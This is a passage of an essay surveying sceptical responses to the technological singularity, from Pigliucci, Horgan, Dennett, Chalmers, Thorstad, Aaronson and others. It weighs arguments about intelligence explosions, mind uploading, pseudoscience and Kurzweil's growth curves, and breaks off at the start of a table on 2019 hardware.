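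Pigliucci's objections to the intelligence explosion itself are scattered through his replies to readers. He thought that people might develop AI, though this was far from certain, that AI might or might not be able to design better AI, and that limits would very likely stop the process. He was probably right about the limits, but they matter only if they lie close to the human level. He gave no reason to think they do, and human brains have been limited by having to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts.

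He also complained that believers treat intelligence as a single thing that anybody can measure on a simple scale. This objection is harder to answer. If intelligence is a bundle of abilities, a machine could improve enormously at some of them and hardly at all at others, and the phrase "more intelligent than a human" would have no definite meaning. Good's argument still works if it is restated in terms of one ability, designing better machines, but it then no longer guarantees a machine that is superhuman in every respect.

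AlexSL raised a practical difficulty that the essay does not mention. Kurzweil had written that an hour would bring a century of progress once scientists were a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster. His figure accounts only for the speed, since a million hours is about 114 years. AlexSL pointed out that scientists and engineers also have to run experiments and build prototypes, which do not speed up just because somebody thinks faster. A self-improving machine would have to build and test each new version of itself. AlexSL goes too far in saying that this blows the singularity "out of the water", because although a new chip needs a factory and months of work, a machine can test a change to its software on computers it already has. The need for experiments limits the speed of an intelligence explosion, but how much depends on how much of the improvement is in software.

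### Pigliucci's own test for pseudoscience

In the essay, Pigliucci calls Kurzweil a pseudoscientific crank without saying what makes something pseudoscience. Two years later, he and the philosopher Maarten Boudry edited *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013), a collection of essays on that question, which is known as the demarcation problem.

Karl Popper gave the best-known answer, that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show it to be wrong. Kurzweil does well by this standard, because a machine will either pass a properly specified Turing test by the end of 2029 or fail to. But astrology also does well, because researchers can test astrologers' claims, which have failed every properly controlled test. Pigliucci therefore argued in *The Demarcation Problem*, his own chapter of the book, that falsifiability alone was not enough to separate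 science from pseudoscience.

On the philosophy blog Error Statistics, *Popper on pseudoscience* (2015) objected that Pigliucci had misread Popper, who never thought logical falsifiability was enough to make a theory scientific. Popper's conditions, which Pigliucci's chapter lists, also favour risky predictions and count against theories that their supporters rescue with special excuses. By that standard, the charge against Kurzweil depends a good deal on what he does when a prediction fails.

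Another philosopher, Larry Laudan, had argued in 1983 that people should stop using the word "pseudoscience", since nobody had found a set of conditions that all sciences meet and all pseudosciences fail. Pigliucci agreed that there is no such set, but saw no need for one. Ludwig Wittgenstein had observed that no single feature is common to all games. Solitaire, for example, has no opponent. People still know what a game is, because games resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. Pigliucci proposed treating science and pseudoscience the same way, as matters of degree.

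Pigliucci suggested starting with two scales, empirical support and theoretical understanding, which includes internal coherence and agreement with the rest of science. Particle physics scores high on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics and no new evidence, while many social sciences have plenty of evidence and incomplete theory. The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is a quasi-science, with no findings so far and foundations that he called "sketchy at best". Astrology, intelligent design and the denial that HIV causes AIDS score low on both scales.

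Pigliucci did not place the singularity on this chart. Its main claims would land in different parts of it:

| Claim | Theory | Evidence | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar grows exponentially | Partial: feedback could explain growth but does not fix its rate | Strong for the twentieth century | Social science |
| Every evolutionary process accelerates | Poor: conflicts with evolutionary biology | Poor: depends on the choice of milestones | Pseudoscience |
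| Self-improving machines would far surpass people | A coherent argument with an unknown rate of return | Very little when Pigliucci wrote | SETI |
| The universe is destined to wake up | None | None | Pseudoscience |

The third claim's status is the most likely to change, because researchers can measure how much AI systems contribute to the design of better ones. Placing it beside SETI creates a problem for the Pigliucci paradox, which needs an estimate of how many civilisations the galaxy has produced. That estimate comes from SETI, whose foundations Pigliucci considered sketchy, so it can hardly support a conclusive argument.

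Other criteria give similarly mixed results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes a three-part test by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A statement is pseudoscientific if it concerns a matter within the domain of science, is too unreliable to be trusted at all, and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents present it as the most reliable knowledge on its subject. The universal law of acceleration arguably meets all three conditions, since Kurzweil calls it a law and biologists reject it. The price trend does not meet the second, because it describes real machines reasonably well.

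Gregory Dawes, also cited in the encyclopedia, treats a theory's exclusion from the relevant scientific research tradition as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to regard it as pseudoscience. The universal law does badly by this standard too, because no branch of evolutionary biology uses it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science*, philosophers agree much more about particular cases than about general criteria. They can therefore classify astrology without agreeing on general criteria, but this is less helpful for the singularity, where people disagree about the case as well. Pigliucci's later and milder phrase, "borderline pseudoscience", is roughly an average of the table, and it hides the difference between a claim that contradicts established biology and one that merely lacked evidence in 2013.

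### Horgan and Dennett

Horgan was as scornful as Pigliucci, writing of a "cult" and the "rapture of the geeks", but his main argument was different. He compared Kurzweil's promises with what laboratories were finding. Kurzweil had argued from the small size of the genome, about 50 million bytes when compressed, that the brain is manageable. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent a decade or two discovering ever deeper levels of complexity.

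Kurzweil's figure may be a fair estimate of the information in the genome, but it is a poor guide to how hard the brain is to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet players have spent centuries learning to play it well. Horgan therefore has a good objection to the plan to build AI by reverse-engineering the brain. The objection is weak against machines that learn from text, since engineers built them without first working out how the brain learns.

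He also pointed to medicine, where Kurzweil's hopes were highest. Ten years after President Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome, the *New York Times* reported that geneticists still had little idea where to find the causes of common illnesses. Targeted cancer drugs had disappointed, and trials of Alzheimer's treatments had mostly failed. Some benefits have arrived since, including a gene-editing therapy for sickle-cell disease that regulators first approved in 2023, but they do not amount to the immortality that Horgan was mocking. His evidence is still a useful warning that the price of reading a genome can fall sharply while cures arrive slowly.

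Horgan dismissed the argument that the singularity is credible because clever and successful people believe in it. He wrote that he knew clever Catholics and Buddhists, and their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. He was just as dismissive of the intelligence explosion. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he cited Yudkowsky's beliefs about machines and a famous geneticist's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people believing things he finds preposterous. This is the incredulity that Pigliucci's reader had warned against.

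The philosopher Daniel Dennett conceded much more, granting that the singularity might be possible in principle. In *The Singularity*, his answer to Edge's 2015 question about machines that think, he wrote that the idea has the marks of an urban legend. It combines some scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder, in this case that robots will rule us. He objected that it distracts people from a nearer danger, that they will hand control of civilisation to machines that cannot think.

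Dennett explained how this could happen through a series of sensible decisions. Nobody does long arithmetic by hand when a calculator is faster, and a satellite navigator keeps track of a route better than its owner. If a diagnostic program proves more reliable than human doctors, patients will want its diagnosis, and a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit. But people tend to credit such programs with more understanding than they have, as they did with Eliza, a simple conversation program of the 1960s, and they lose skills they no longer practise. He feared that machines would receive "authority far beyond their competence".

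None of this shows that superhuman machines are impossible or far off, and a story that spreads like an urban legend can still be true. Dennett's argument is about priorities, and it works only if attention to one danger distracts from the other. The two concerns overlap more than he allowed, because people who worry about superhuman machines also worry about how much control to give them. His description of machines as clueless in almost all regards fitted the programs of 2015 far better than those of 2026. The danger of misplaced trust remains, and it may be greater with a capable machine, because people have less reason to check its work.

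## Sceptics who reject Kurzweil but expect superhuman machines

Horgan's 2008 interview with Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads.tv went badly. Horgan later explained in Scientific American that he had wrongly taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. The mistake would have been smaller in 1996, when Yudkowsky wrote an essay that extended the doubling of computer speed to reach a singularity by 2021. By the time the philosopher David Chalmers cited that essay in *The Singularity* (2010), Yudkowsky had marked it "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the date or the argument from hardware. He still expected machines far more intelligent than people, but he based this on Good's argument, which does not depend on Kurzweil's curves.

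Luke Muehlhauser wrote "What Should Skeptics Believe about the Singularity?" as a guest post on Chris Hallquist's blog. Muehlhauser ran the website Common Sense Atheism before he became executive director of Yudkowsky's institute. Hallquist explained that Muehlhauser wanted to lay out the various claims people make about the singularity so that sceptics could test them with their usual tools, and was not trying to convert anyone to all his beliefs.

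Richard Carrier, a historian who also writes about atheism, responded to Muehlhauser's post in *How to Be Skeptical of a Technological Singularity*. He told readers that if they read only one thing on the subject, it should be that post, and called it a model of how to approach speculative claims. Some of his readers were unimpressed. One, who had worked in AI for about 15 years, wrote that programs did impressive things only under tight constraints and with a lot of human tweaking. Apple's Siri could find a map but could not explain why driving off a cliff might be a bad idea, which any current chatbot can do. Another reader, a programmer, thought AI probable but expected it to improve slowly, without a sudden leap. This doubt has lasted better because it is about an intelligence explosion rather than what machines can do.

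### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after.

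If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ unless a defeater intervenes. Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained that Chalmers refused to define any of these terms. The paper does define them, though its comparison with a mouse does not really measure anything.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Unlike Kurzweil, he considered hardware trends a poor guide to timing, because he thought that the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

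In Chalmers's argument, a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It could be a lack of interest, deliberate prevention, or a disaster such as a nuclear war. The definition has to be this narrow because, if a defeater were anything that prevented a singularity, his conclusion that there will be a singularity unless there are defeaters would be true by definition.

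Chalmers gave two arguments for the first premise. The first was that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws, and engineers should eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second was that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck. This is hard to rule out, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

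Several critics have denied that a computer could do what a brain does. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answered that an AI need not be a conventional computer, so engineers could build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher John Searle argued that even a perfect imitation of a brain might lack a mind. Chalmers set this objection aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. If a machine produces superintelligent results, it will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

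The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because people cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Copying a brain into a computer may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

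The third premise is Good's argument, and it needs an assumption that Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thought the thesis was perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument. He also pointed out that it only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for enough generations.

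Pigliucci's objection that intelligence is not a single measurable thing has an answer in the same paper, where Chalmers restated the argument without the word "intelligence", using two abilities. The first, such as programming, must allow systems that are better at it to create systems that are better still. The second, such as scientific reasoning, must be one that people care about, and it must rise when the first does. This replaces a vague assumption with one that researchers can test by checking whether systems that get better at programming also get better at science. The two abilities need not belong to the same machine, because a brilliant programmer with no talent for science might still write a program that is good at it.

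Chalmers concluded that the most likely obstacles were motivational. People might decide not to build such machines or might forbid them, and the machines might not want successors. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

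### The photosynthesis debate

Pigliucci and Yudkowsky discussed the singularity on Bloggingheads.tv in 2010. Volunteers later transcribed the conversation for Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, which announced the result in *New Transcript*. Yudkowsky began by separating three meanings of "singularity", but Pigliucci soon turned to whether a machine could have a mind.

Pigliucci's main argument was a comparison with photosynthesis. Biologists understand its chemistry well and can simulate every reaction in a computer, but the simulation will never produce any sugar. He concluded that the process depends on its physical materials as well as its logical structure. He thought the same might be true of the mind, and suggested that it might need carbon, as living things do.

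Yudkowsky replied that a machine that can solve problems across a sufficiently broad range of subjects is intelligent, because that is what the word means. Simulating intelligence is like simulating arithmetic. Simulated sugar can't sweeten anything, but a simulated calculator that adds 17 and 25 gets 42, and that answer is as useful as a real calculator's.

The blogger Disagreeable Me developed this reply in *Consciousness Is Not Like Photosynthesis* (2013), arguing that the brain's main job is to process information and control the body through signals, and that information does not depend on the material that carries it. A novel is the same novel whether it is a paperback, an audiobook or an ebook. The brain also makes hormones and other chemicals, but an electronic replacement could do without them if it had another way to do their work.

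This reply succeeds for intelligence, because if a simulated mathematician finds a proof, the proof is valid and other mathematicians can use it. The reply is much less secure for consciousness. Disagreeable Me dismissed the idea that consciousness is a physical substance or state of matter as outmoded, like the belief in a special life force. But Pigliucci thinks consciousness depends on something in the biology of brains that nobody yet understands, and calling this view old-fashioned does not refute it.

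Disagreeable Me also argued that consciousness is probably inseparable from the brain's work, because natural selection would not have favoured it if brains could do all their work without it. A reader called BazookaJoe agreed with the conclusion but not the argument, since evolution produces plenty of side effects, and a conscious brain may have been the easiest kind of clever brain to make out of cells.

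Pigliucci's doubt about silicon could matter to how capable machines become if some organic materials allowed much faster computation. A listener suggested that they might, just as quantum computers can be much faster than ordinary ones at certain tasks. The listener thought this argument was weak, because the brain seems to be an ordinary neural network, but not ridiculous. Even if the suggestion were right, engineers could build computers out of the better material.

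Several listeners complained that the two men had talked past each other. Pigliucci kept using the sugar comparison, which makes sense as an argument about consciousness, and Yudkowsky kept explaining why it fails for intelligence. Richard, a reader of Disagreeable Me's post, could not work out whether Pigliucci thought a computer could behave like a human brain. Richard wrote that if it can, it can do what brains do, including develop better AI, and biology has little relevance to the singularity. Disagreeable Me thought Pigliucci was agnostic on the point. Richard's criticism is fair, because Good's argument requires only a machine that can design other machines.

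### Pigliucci and Chalmers on mind uploading

Consciousness matters much more for mind uploading. Someone who hopes to live forever as a program will want to know whether the program would feel anything and whether it would be the same person. Chalmers discussed both questions in a chapter of *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), which he excerpted from his 2010 paper, and Pigliucci replied in the next chapter. The philosopher John Danaher assessed the exchange in two posts for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

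Chalmers is a functionalist, meaning he thinks a mind depends on what its parts do, not what they are made of. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job. The person's behaviour would never change, but their consciousness would have to vanish suddenly, fade gradually or remain. It would be strange for consciousness to vanish with a single neuron, and stranger still if the surgeons replaced that neuron one molecule at a time. If it faded, the person would still describe vivid colours while barely seeing them, and would be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers therefore thought it most likely that consciousness would remain.

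Danaher leans towards functionalism, but he found two weaknesses in Chalmers's argument. The case against fading may assume that experience depends on function, which is what Chalmers was trying to prove. Chalmers also assumed that somebody could make a perfect functional replacement for a neuron. Engineers can build an artificial heart because they can see from the outside what a heart has to do, but nobody can see in this way which details of a neuron matter to consciousness.

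Pigliucci attacked the theory that the mind is a kind of computation, citing Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who had helped found the theory. Fodor came to think that computation explains specialised mental processes but not "global" ones, which draw on anything a person knows. In the second post, Danaher complained that Pigliucci had appealed to Fodor's authority without giving his reasons or mentioning the psychologist Steven Pinker's reply. Pigliucci also argued that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church had never shown that every possible machine is equivalent to a standard computer. This is true, but neither Danaher nor Chalmers thought uploading requires a standard computer.

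Danaher thought Pigliucci's argument about functionalism was stronger. Neurons grow, form connections, and release and respond to chemicals, and most materials cannot do all of this. Experiments would have to settle whether silicon neurons could work as well as carbon ones, and Pigliucci wrote that "they might or might not, we do not know". Danaher agreed that this is a real obstacle that justifies doubt about uploading, but not the conclusion that it is impossible, since people often learn to make things they once could not.

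Pigliucci argued that scanning a man's brain to build a digital copy, and destroying the brain in the process, would be suicide or murder. If the machine left the brain intact, the man would carry on living and the copy would plainly be someone else. Pigliucci saw no difference between that copy and one made when the original brain is destroyed. Danaher pointed out that Chalmers had made the same argument. Chalmers based his hope of survival on gradual replacement, in which each small step seems to leave the same person in place. Pigliucci did not discuss gradual replacement.

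Pigliucci's arguments have very different consequences for capable machines, conscious machines and uploaded people:

| If Pigliucci is right that... | Could a machine still outthink people? | Could it be conscious? | Could a person survive as an upload? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a simulation lacks the physical product | Yes | Not by simulation alone | Not as a simulation |
| silicon neurons may not work | Yes, if its design does not copy neurons | Unknown | Perhaps not in silicon |
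| global thought is not computation | Not if it is a standard computer | Not if it is a standard computer | Not on a standard computer |
| a copy is not the original | Yes | Yes | Not by scanning and copying |

Only the claim about global thought counts against superhuman machines. It has also held up the worst, since language models now reason about almost any subject on standard computers.

### Thorstad's objection

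Thorstad (2024) made the best objection to the intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argued that no one had given good reasons to expect self-improving machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His objection has nothing to do with consciousness, and he was willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea.

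Fast growth often stops. In 1960, when population growth was accelerating, a well-known model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. It is now a little over eight billion. Thorstad argues that rapid growth at one time is not evidence that it will last through many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad expected good ideas to become harder to find, as fish in a pond become harder to catch once the slow ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research as research productivity fell eighteenfold. He thought machines would face the same problem, because the difficulty lies in the subject rather than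 the researcher.

Walsh (2016) had made a similar argument about AI itself in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He cited Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better.

The reply is that a self-improving machine would also increase the amount of research. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law can be used to estimate the increase needed. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. If research had to grow eighteenfold to sustain them, each doubling required about 14% more research than the one before. Twice as much computing power could run twice as many AI researchers, whereas better chips do not increase the number of human researchers. If each doubling of computing power added more than 14% to the useful research, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. The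 14% comes from one industry and may be much higher for AI software, so this does not prove that there will be an intelligence explosion, but it does show that declining research productivity is not enough to rule one out.

Bottlenecks are a better objection. If machines could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process would become at most ten times as fast. Like Pigliucci's reader AlexSL, Thorstad pointed to physical work that a clever designer cannot hurry much, such as mining materials and generating electricity. Such a bottleneck limits an explosion without preventing superhuman machines, and research at ten times the present speed would still fit a century of progress into a decade.

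Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and modelling oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But whether the gains in chess and Go are linear depends on the scale. Players of both games have Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each decade, which is exponential growth. Chalmers had warned that an argument about growth can succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic one. The other tasks do not use Elo ratings, so Thorstad's evidence from them stands, although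 the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has since grown exponentially.

Thorstad was most persuasive when he examined the supporters' evidence. Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis with a single example: Turing was relatively little better at design than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that the example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also not obvious that the difference in ability was small, or that Turing's machines could design anything.

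He had a similar objection to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about the explosion. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This result depends on Bostrom's assumption that improvement becomes easier as machines become more intelligent. He supported the assumption by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In fact the effort had risen enormously, so the history of computing is evidence against his assumption.

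*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives exact conditions for growth to become infinite in a finite time. The times between improvements must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to an infinite one. The researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double their own speed, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

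A machine's ability can become infinite even if the improvements shrink. Suppose that the *n*th improvement adds 1/*n* to its ability and takes 1/*n*^1.01 years. Its ability still becomes infinite after about a century. But if every improvement takes some minimum time, such as a day to test a new design, ability can never become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Real machines presumably have such a minimum, so Thorstad is right to distrust models with infinities. Chalmers also accepted that physics rules out infinite growth, and his argument required only enough growth to leave human intelligence far behind.

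Thorstad therefore has a strong case against confidence in a very fast intelligence explosion and a much weaker one against superhuman machines. He conceded that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Building a machine somewhat better than the best human scientists in every field might require only that kind of research.

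### Why the sceptics disagree

In *The Singularity: Overview and Framework* (2012), Danaher divided the subject into three theses: that there will be an intelligence explosion, that its products will be unfriendly to people, and that it is inevitable. People can accept one and reject the others. Chalmers took the explosion very seriously but denied that it was inevitable, because people might choose to prevent it.

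Pigliucci and Yudkowsky both reject Kurzweil's curves as a basis for prediction, but they disagree about what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent. Pigliucci holds that minds are a biological phenomenon that nobody yet understands, so science cannot support a promise to build one. Yudkowsky counts a machine as intelligent if it solves the problems, and he thinks people could build one without understanding minds, just as evolution produced minds without any understanding. Yudkowsky's definition is the relevant one for Good's argument, though a person deciding whether to be uploaded has good reason to prefer Pigliucci's.

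Thorstad and Chalmers disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad considers explosive growth an extraordinary claim that, by Sagan's motto, requires extraordinary evidence. Chalmers reached the same claim through a series of steps that each seemed plausible, so he wanted opponents to identify the step that fails and supporters to show that nothing would prevent such growth. Plausible steps can still lead to a doubtful conclusion. If each of his three premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

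Even a much lower figure would not have changed Chalmers's advice, because he thought a small chance of a singularity was reason enough to prepare for it. Thorstad argued in a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that people should instead concentrate on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism, which are already doing harm.

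## Sceptics who doubt the growth curves and the dates

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, saw nothing in the laws of physics to prevent a singularity, but thought it was very far away. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post, he agreed with Kurzweil that ending disease and death would be good, and that a machine which argued for its rights with originality and wit ought to get them. Kurzweil expected existing trends to continue almost undisturbed until they met physical limits, but Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" and feared that people might wreck civilisation first. He guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises.

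Aaronson's main reason came from his own field, theoretical computer science. Researchers there can often state a problem exactly, and know what would count as a solution, without any idea how to find one. They learn to ask which easier question somebody has to answer first, and AI seemed to have many such questions. Aaronson had also tried to write a program that would pass the Turing test when he was 12. He finished the user interface but got stuck on the part that was supposed to understand the question.

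These are good reasons for not knowing when AI will arrive, but they do not support an estimate of centuries or millennia. Yudkowsky made this objection in the comments. He agreed that Moore's law could not be used to predict when AI would arrive, but he thought Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build it for knowledge that it was far off. He wrote that flight looked fifty years away or impossible both a hundred years and five years before it was achieved.

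Yudkowsky and Aaronson returned to the subject in a video conversation, which Yudkowsky's institute transcribed as *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on bloggingheads.tv*. Aaronson said their difference was "really a quantitative one". Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI within one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end, while Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Aaronson pointed out that researchers in the 1960s had thought computer vision was a summer project for an undergraduate, when they were really competing with a billion years of evolution.

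Aaronson added that his uncertainty was "in the exponent", so the answer could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. Yudkowsky replied that someone that unsure of the scale should expect AI to take about as long again as it already had, or another 50 or 60 years. He suggested that Aaronson had chosen 5,000 years because it sounded as impressive as the problem felt, rather than by estimating. Aaronson said this was basically correct. His figure is therefore a weak alternative to Kurzweil's dates, which at least come from a calculation that other people can check.

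They also disagreed about how much warning people would get. Yudkowsky had written about nine people in a basement whose mathematics suddenly produces a superintelligence. Aaronson expected a worldwide effort with many intermediate stages, such as AI at the level of an ant and then a frog. Aaronson was right about this, because large companies have built AI over many years and the public has used each generation of models.

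### Aaronson in 2026

Aaronson has since changed his mind about the date. In September 2025 he compared working with OpenAI's GPT-5 to working with a graduate student, and thought it could help a stuck mathematician but probably could not write a whole correct paper. A year later, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that the singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed. He still unloads the dishwasher, but he does not expect to prove another theorem because somebody needs him to. He also wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong.

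The immediate cause was the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. An OpenAI model had solved it for fluids pushed by an outside force, building on an approach by two human mathematicians, but the case without such a force remained open. OpenAI spent at least about $15 million on computing for the 166-page solution.

Three weeks later OpenAI released 372 more results in one day. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, described what this was like for his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently do even slightly better than a standard approximation method. The AI's proof used a construction that she called "alien craziness", and the paper was so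 badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Computer checkers had confirmed some of the 372 results, but hardly anyone understood any of the proofs.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the computer-checkable version runs to 17.4 million lines. In a 2008 post, Aaronson had doubted that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to people, because above a fairly low threshold every computer can simulate every other one, only more slowly. He thought people could follow such minds "in extreme slow motion". That may be true in principle, but reading the Riemann proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 20 months, and understanding why a line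 is there is much harder than reading it.

Aaronson changed his mind because of the news, not because of Kurzweil's curves. He compared his position to accepting Christ only after the Second Coming, because nobody was asking him to trust "arguments and extrapolations" any longer. He credited Yudkowsky, who had told him in 2008 that Moore's law could not be used to predict when AI would arrive. Even so, Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks a far better guess than a few thousand years, so a sceptic can be right that a forecaster's method is weak and still make a worse forecast.

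### Exponentials that run away

In a comment on Aaronson's 2008 post, John Armstrong complained that Kurzweil had his mathematics wrong. An exponential curve grows without limit but never reaches infinity in a finite time, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Aaronson was willing to accept the word "singularity" because a century of exponential growth would be spectacular enough.

The historian Michael Bess extended one of Kurzweil's projections in an online appendix to his book *Our Grandchildren Redesigned*. Kurzweil had written that the twentieth century's progress would take 20 years at the speed of the year 2000, and that people would achieve as much again in 14 years, and then again in seven. Bess kept halving the time and found that after fifteen rounds, roughly 27 years into the future, a century of change would take about eight hours, which he thought absurd.

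That result is absurd, but Kurzweil's assumptions do not lead to it so quickly. If the speed of progress doubles every ten years, as he claimed, the successive periods last about 13 years, then 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4. The first two are close to Kurzweil's 14 and 7, but the later ones shrink much more slowly than Bess assumed and do not reach eight hours until about 2144. A century of change in eight hours may be no more believable in 2144, and Bess could fairly reply that Kurzweil never said where the process stops.

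Bess also compared exponential growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which always ends because the fuel runs out or the explosion scatters it. But the reaction can destroy a city before it ends. To undermine Kurzweil's forecast, a critic has to show that a trend will end *before* it produces machines as capable as people.

Greg Fish, a blogger who worked in computing, objected to "pretty charts devoid of practical meaning" in *the skeptic's guide to the singularity* (2009). He wrote that he wanted to build some of the machines Kurzweil described and was continuing his education in the hope of doing so. An engineer who wants to send tiny robots to destroy tumours has to spend years learning biology and medicine, and cannot learn from a line on a graph what the robots must do or how they might fail. Fish offered no dates of his own. His point is that a forecast of when something will be possible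 is much more convincing when it lists the problems that somebody has to solve first.

### How to bend a line upwards

Kurzweil's forecast for computers depends on the rate of growth increasing over time. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line and double exponential growth bends upwards. Kurzweil found this bend in the history of chips by plotting a series of points for silicon together with one much older, pre-silicon point, from a time when a different technology was improving at a different rate. A curve fitted through all the points has to bend to reach the oldest one, and it keeps bending when extended into the future.

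An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose one technology doubles its performance every three years from 1940 to 1970, and its replacement doubles every two years from 1970 to 2000. That is ten doublings followed by fifteen. Each technology doubles at a constant rate, but a smooth curve through the performance levels in 1940, 1970 and 2000 gives 20 doublings in the next 30 years and 25 in the 30 after that. By 2060 the curve is about 33,000 times higher than if performance had kept doubling every two years.

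Kurzweil would say that changes of technology produce the acceleration, because each new paradigm improves faster than the last. But then his forecast depends on another, still faster technology arriving on time, and a curve fitted to old machines can't show whether one will. Chip designers had better evidence about what was coming. Around 2000, manufacturers were racing to beat the industry's official roadmap, which made progress look faster than exponential for a while, and engineers generally expected this to be temporary. They also knew that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, a problem undergraduates were already learning about when Kurzweil was forecasting double exponential growth. Until the mid-2000s, each smaller transistor used proportionately less power, so makers could run it faster without overheating the chip. When that ended, clock speeds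 stalled at a few billion cycles a second, though makers continued to fit more transistors on each chip.

Tyler Emerson defended Kurzweil in the comments on John Quiggin's 2005 review. He argued that a century of growth in computing through five kinds of hardware puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects it to stop. A reader called abb1 replied that plenty of things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Emerson is right that the record is some evidence, since anyone who had bet against cheaper computing in the twentieth century would have lost repeatedly. But he conceded that such trends are more useful for seeing the general direction than for predicting when a singularity might come.

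### The brain-equivalent computer of 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* offers a direct test of the growth curve. It predicts that in 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money will match the human brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Adjusted for inflation, that price is about $6,100.

The answer depends on what counts as a calculation. Computers can store numbers with 32 binary digits or, less precisely, with 16, and chips designed for neural networks are much faster at the less precise calculations. Apple's iMac Pro started at about $5,000. Nvidia's Titan RTX, one of the fastest graphics cards sold for desktop computers, cost $2,500, so the budget would cover two of them and a cheap computer to put them in.

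| Hardware on sale in 2019 | Precision | Peak calculations a second | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
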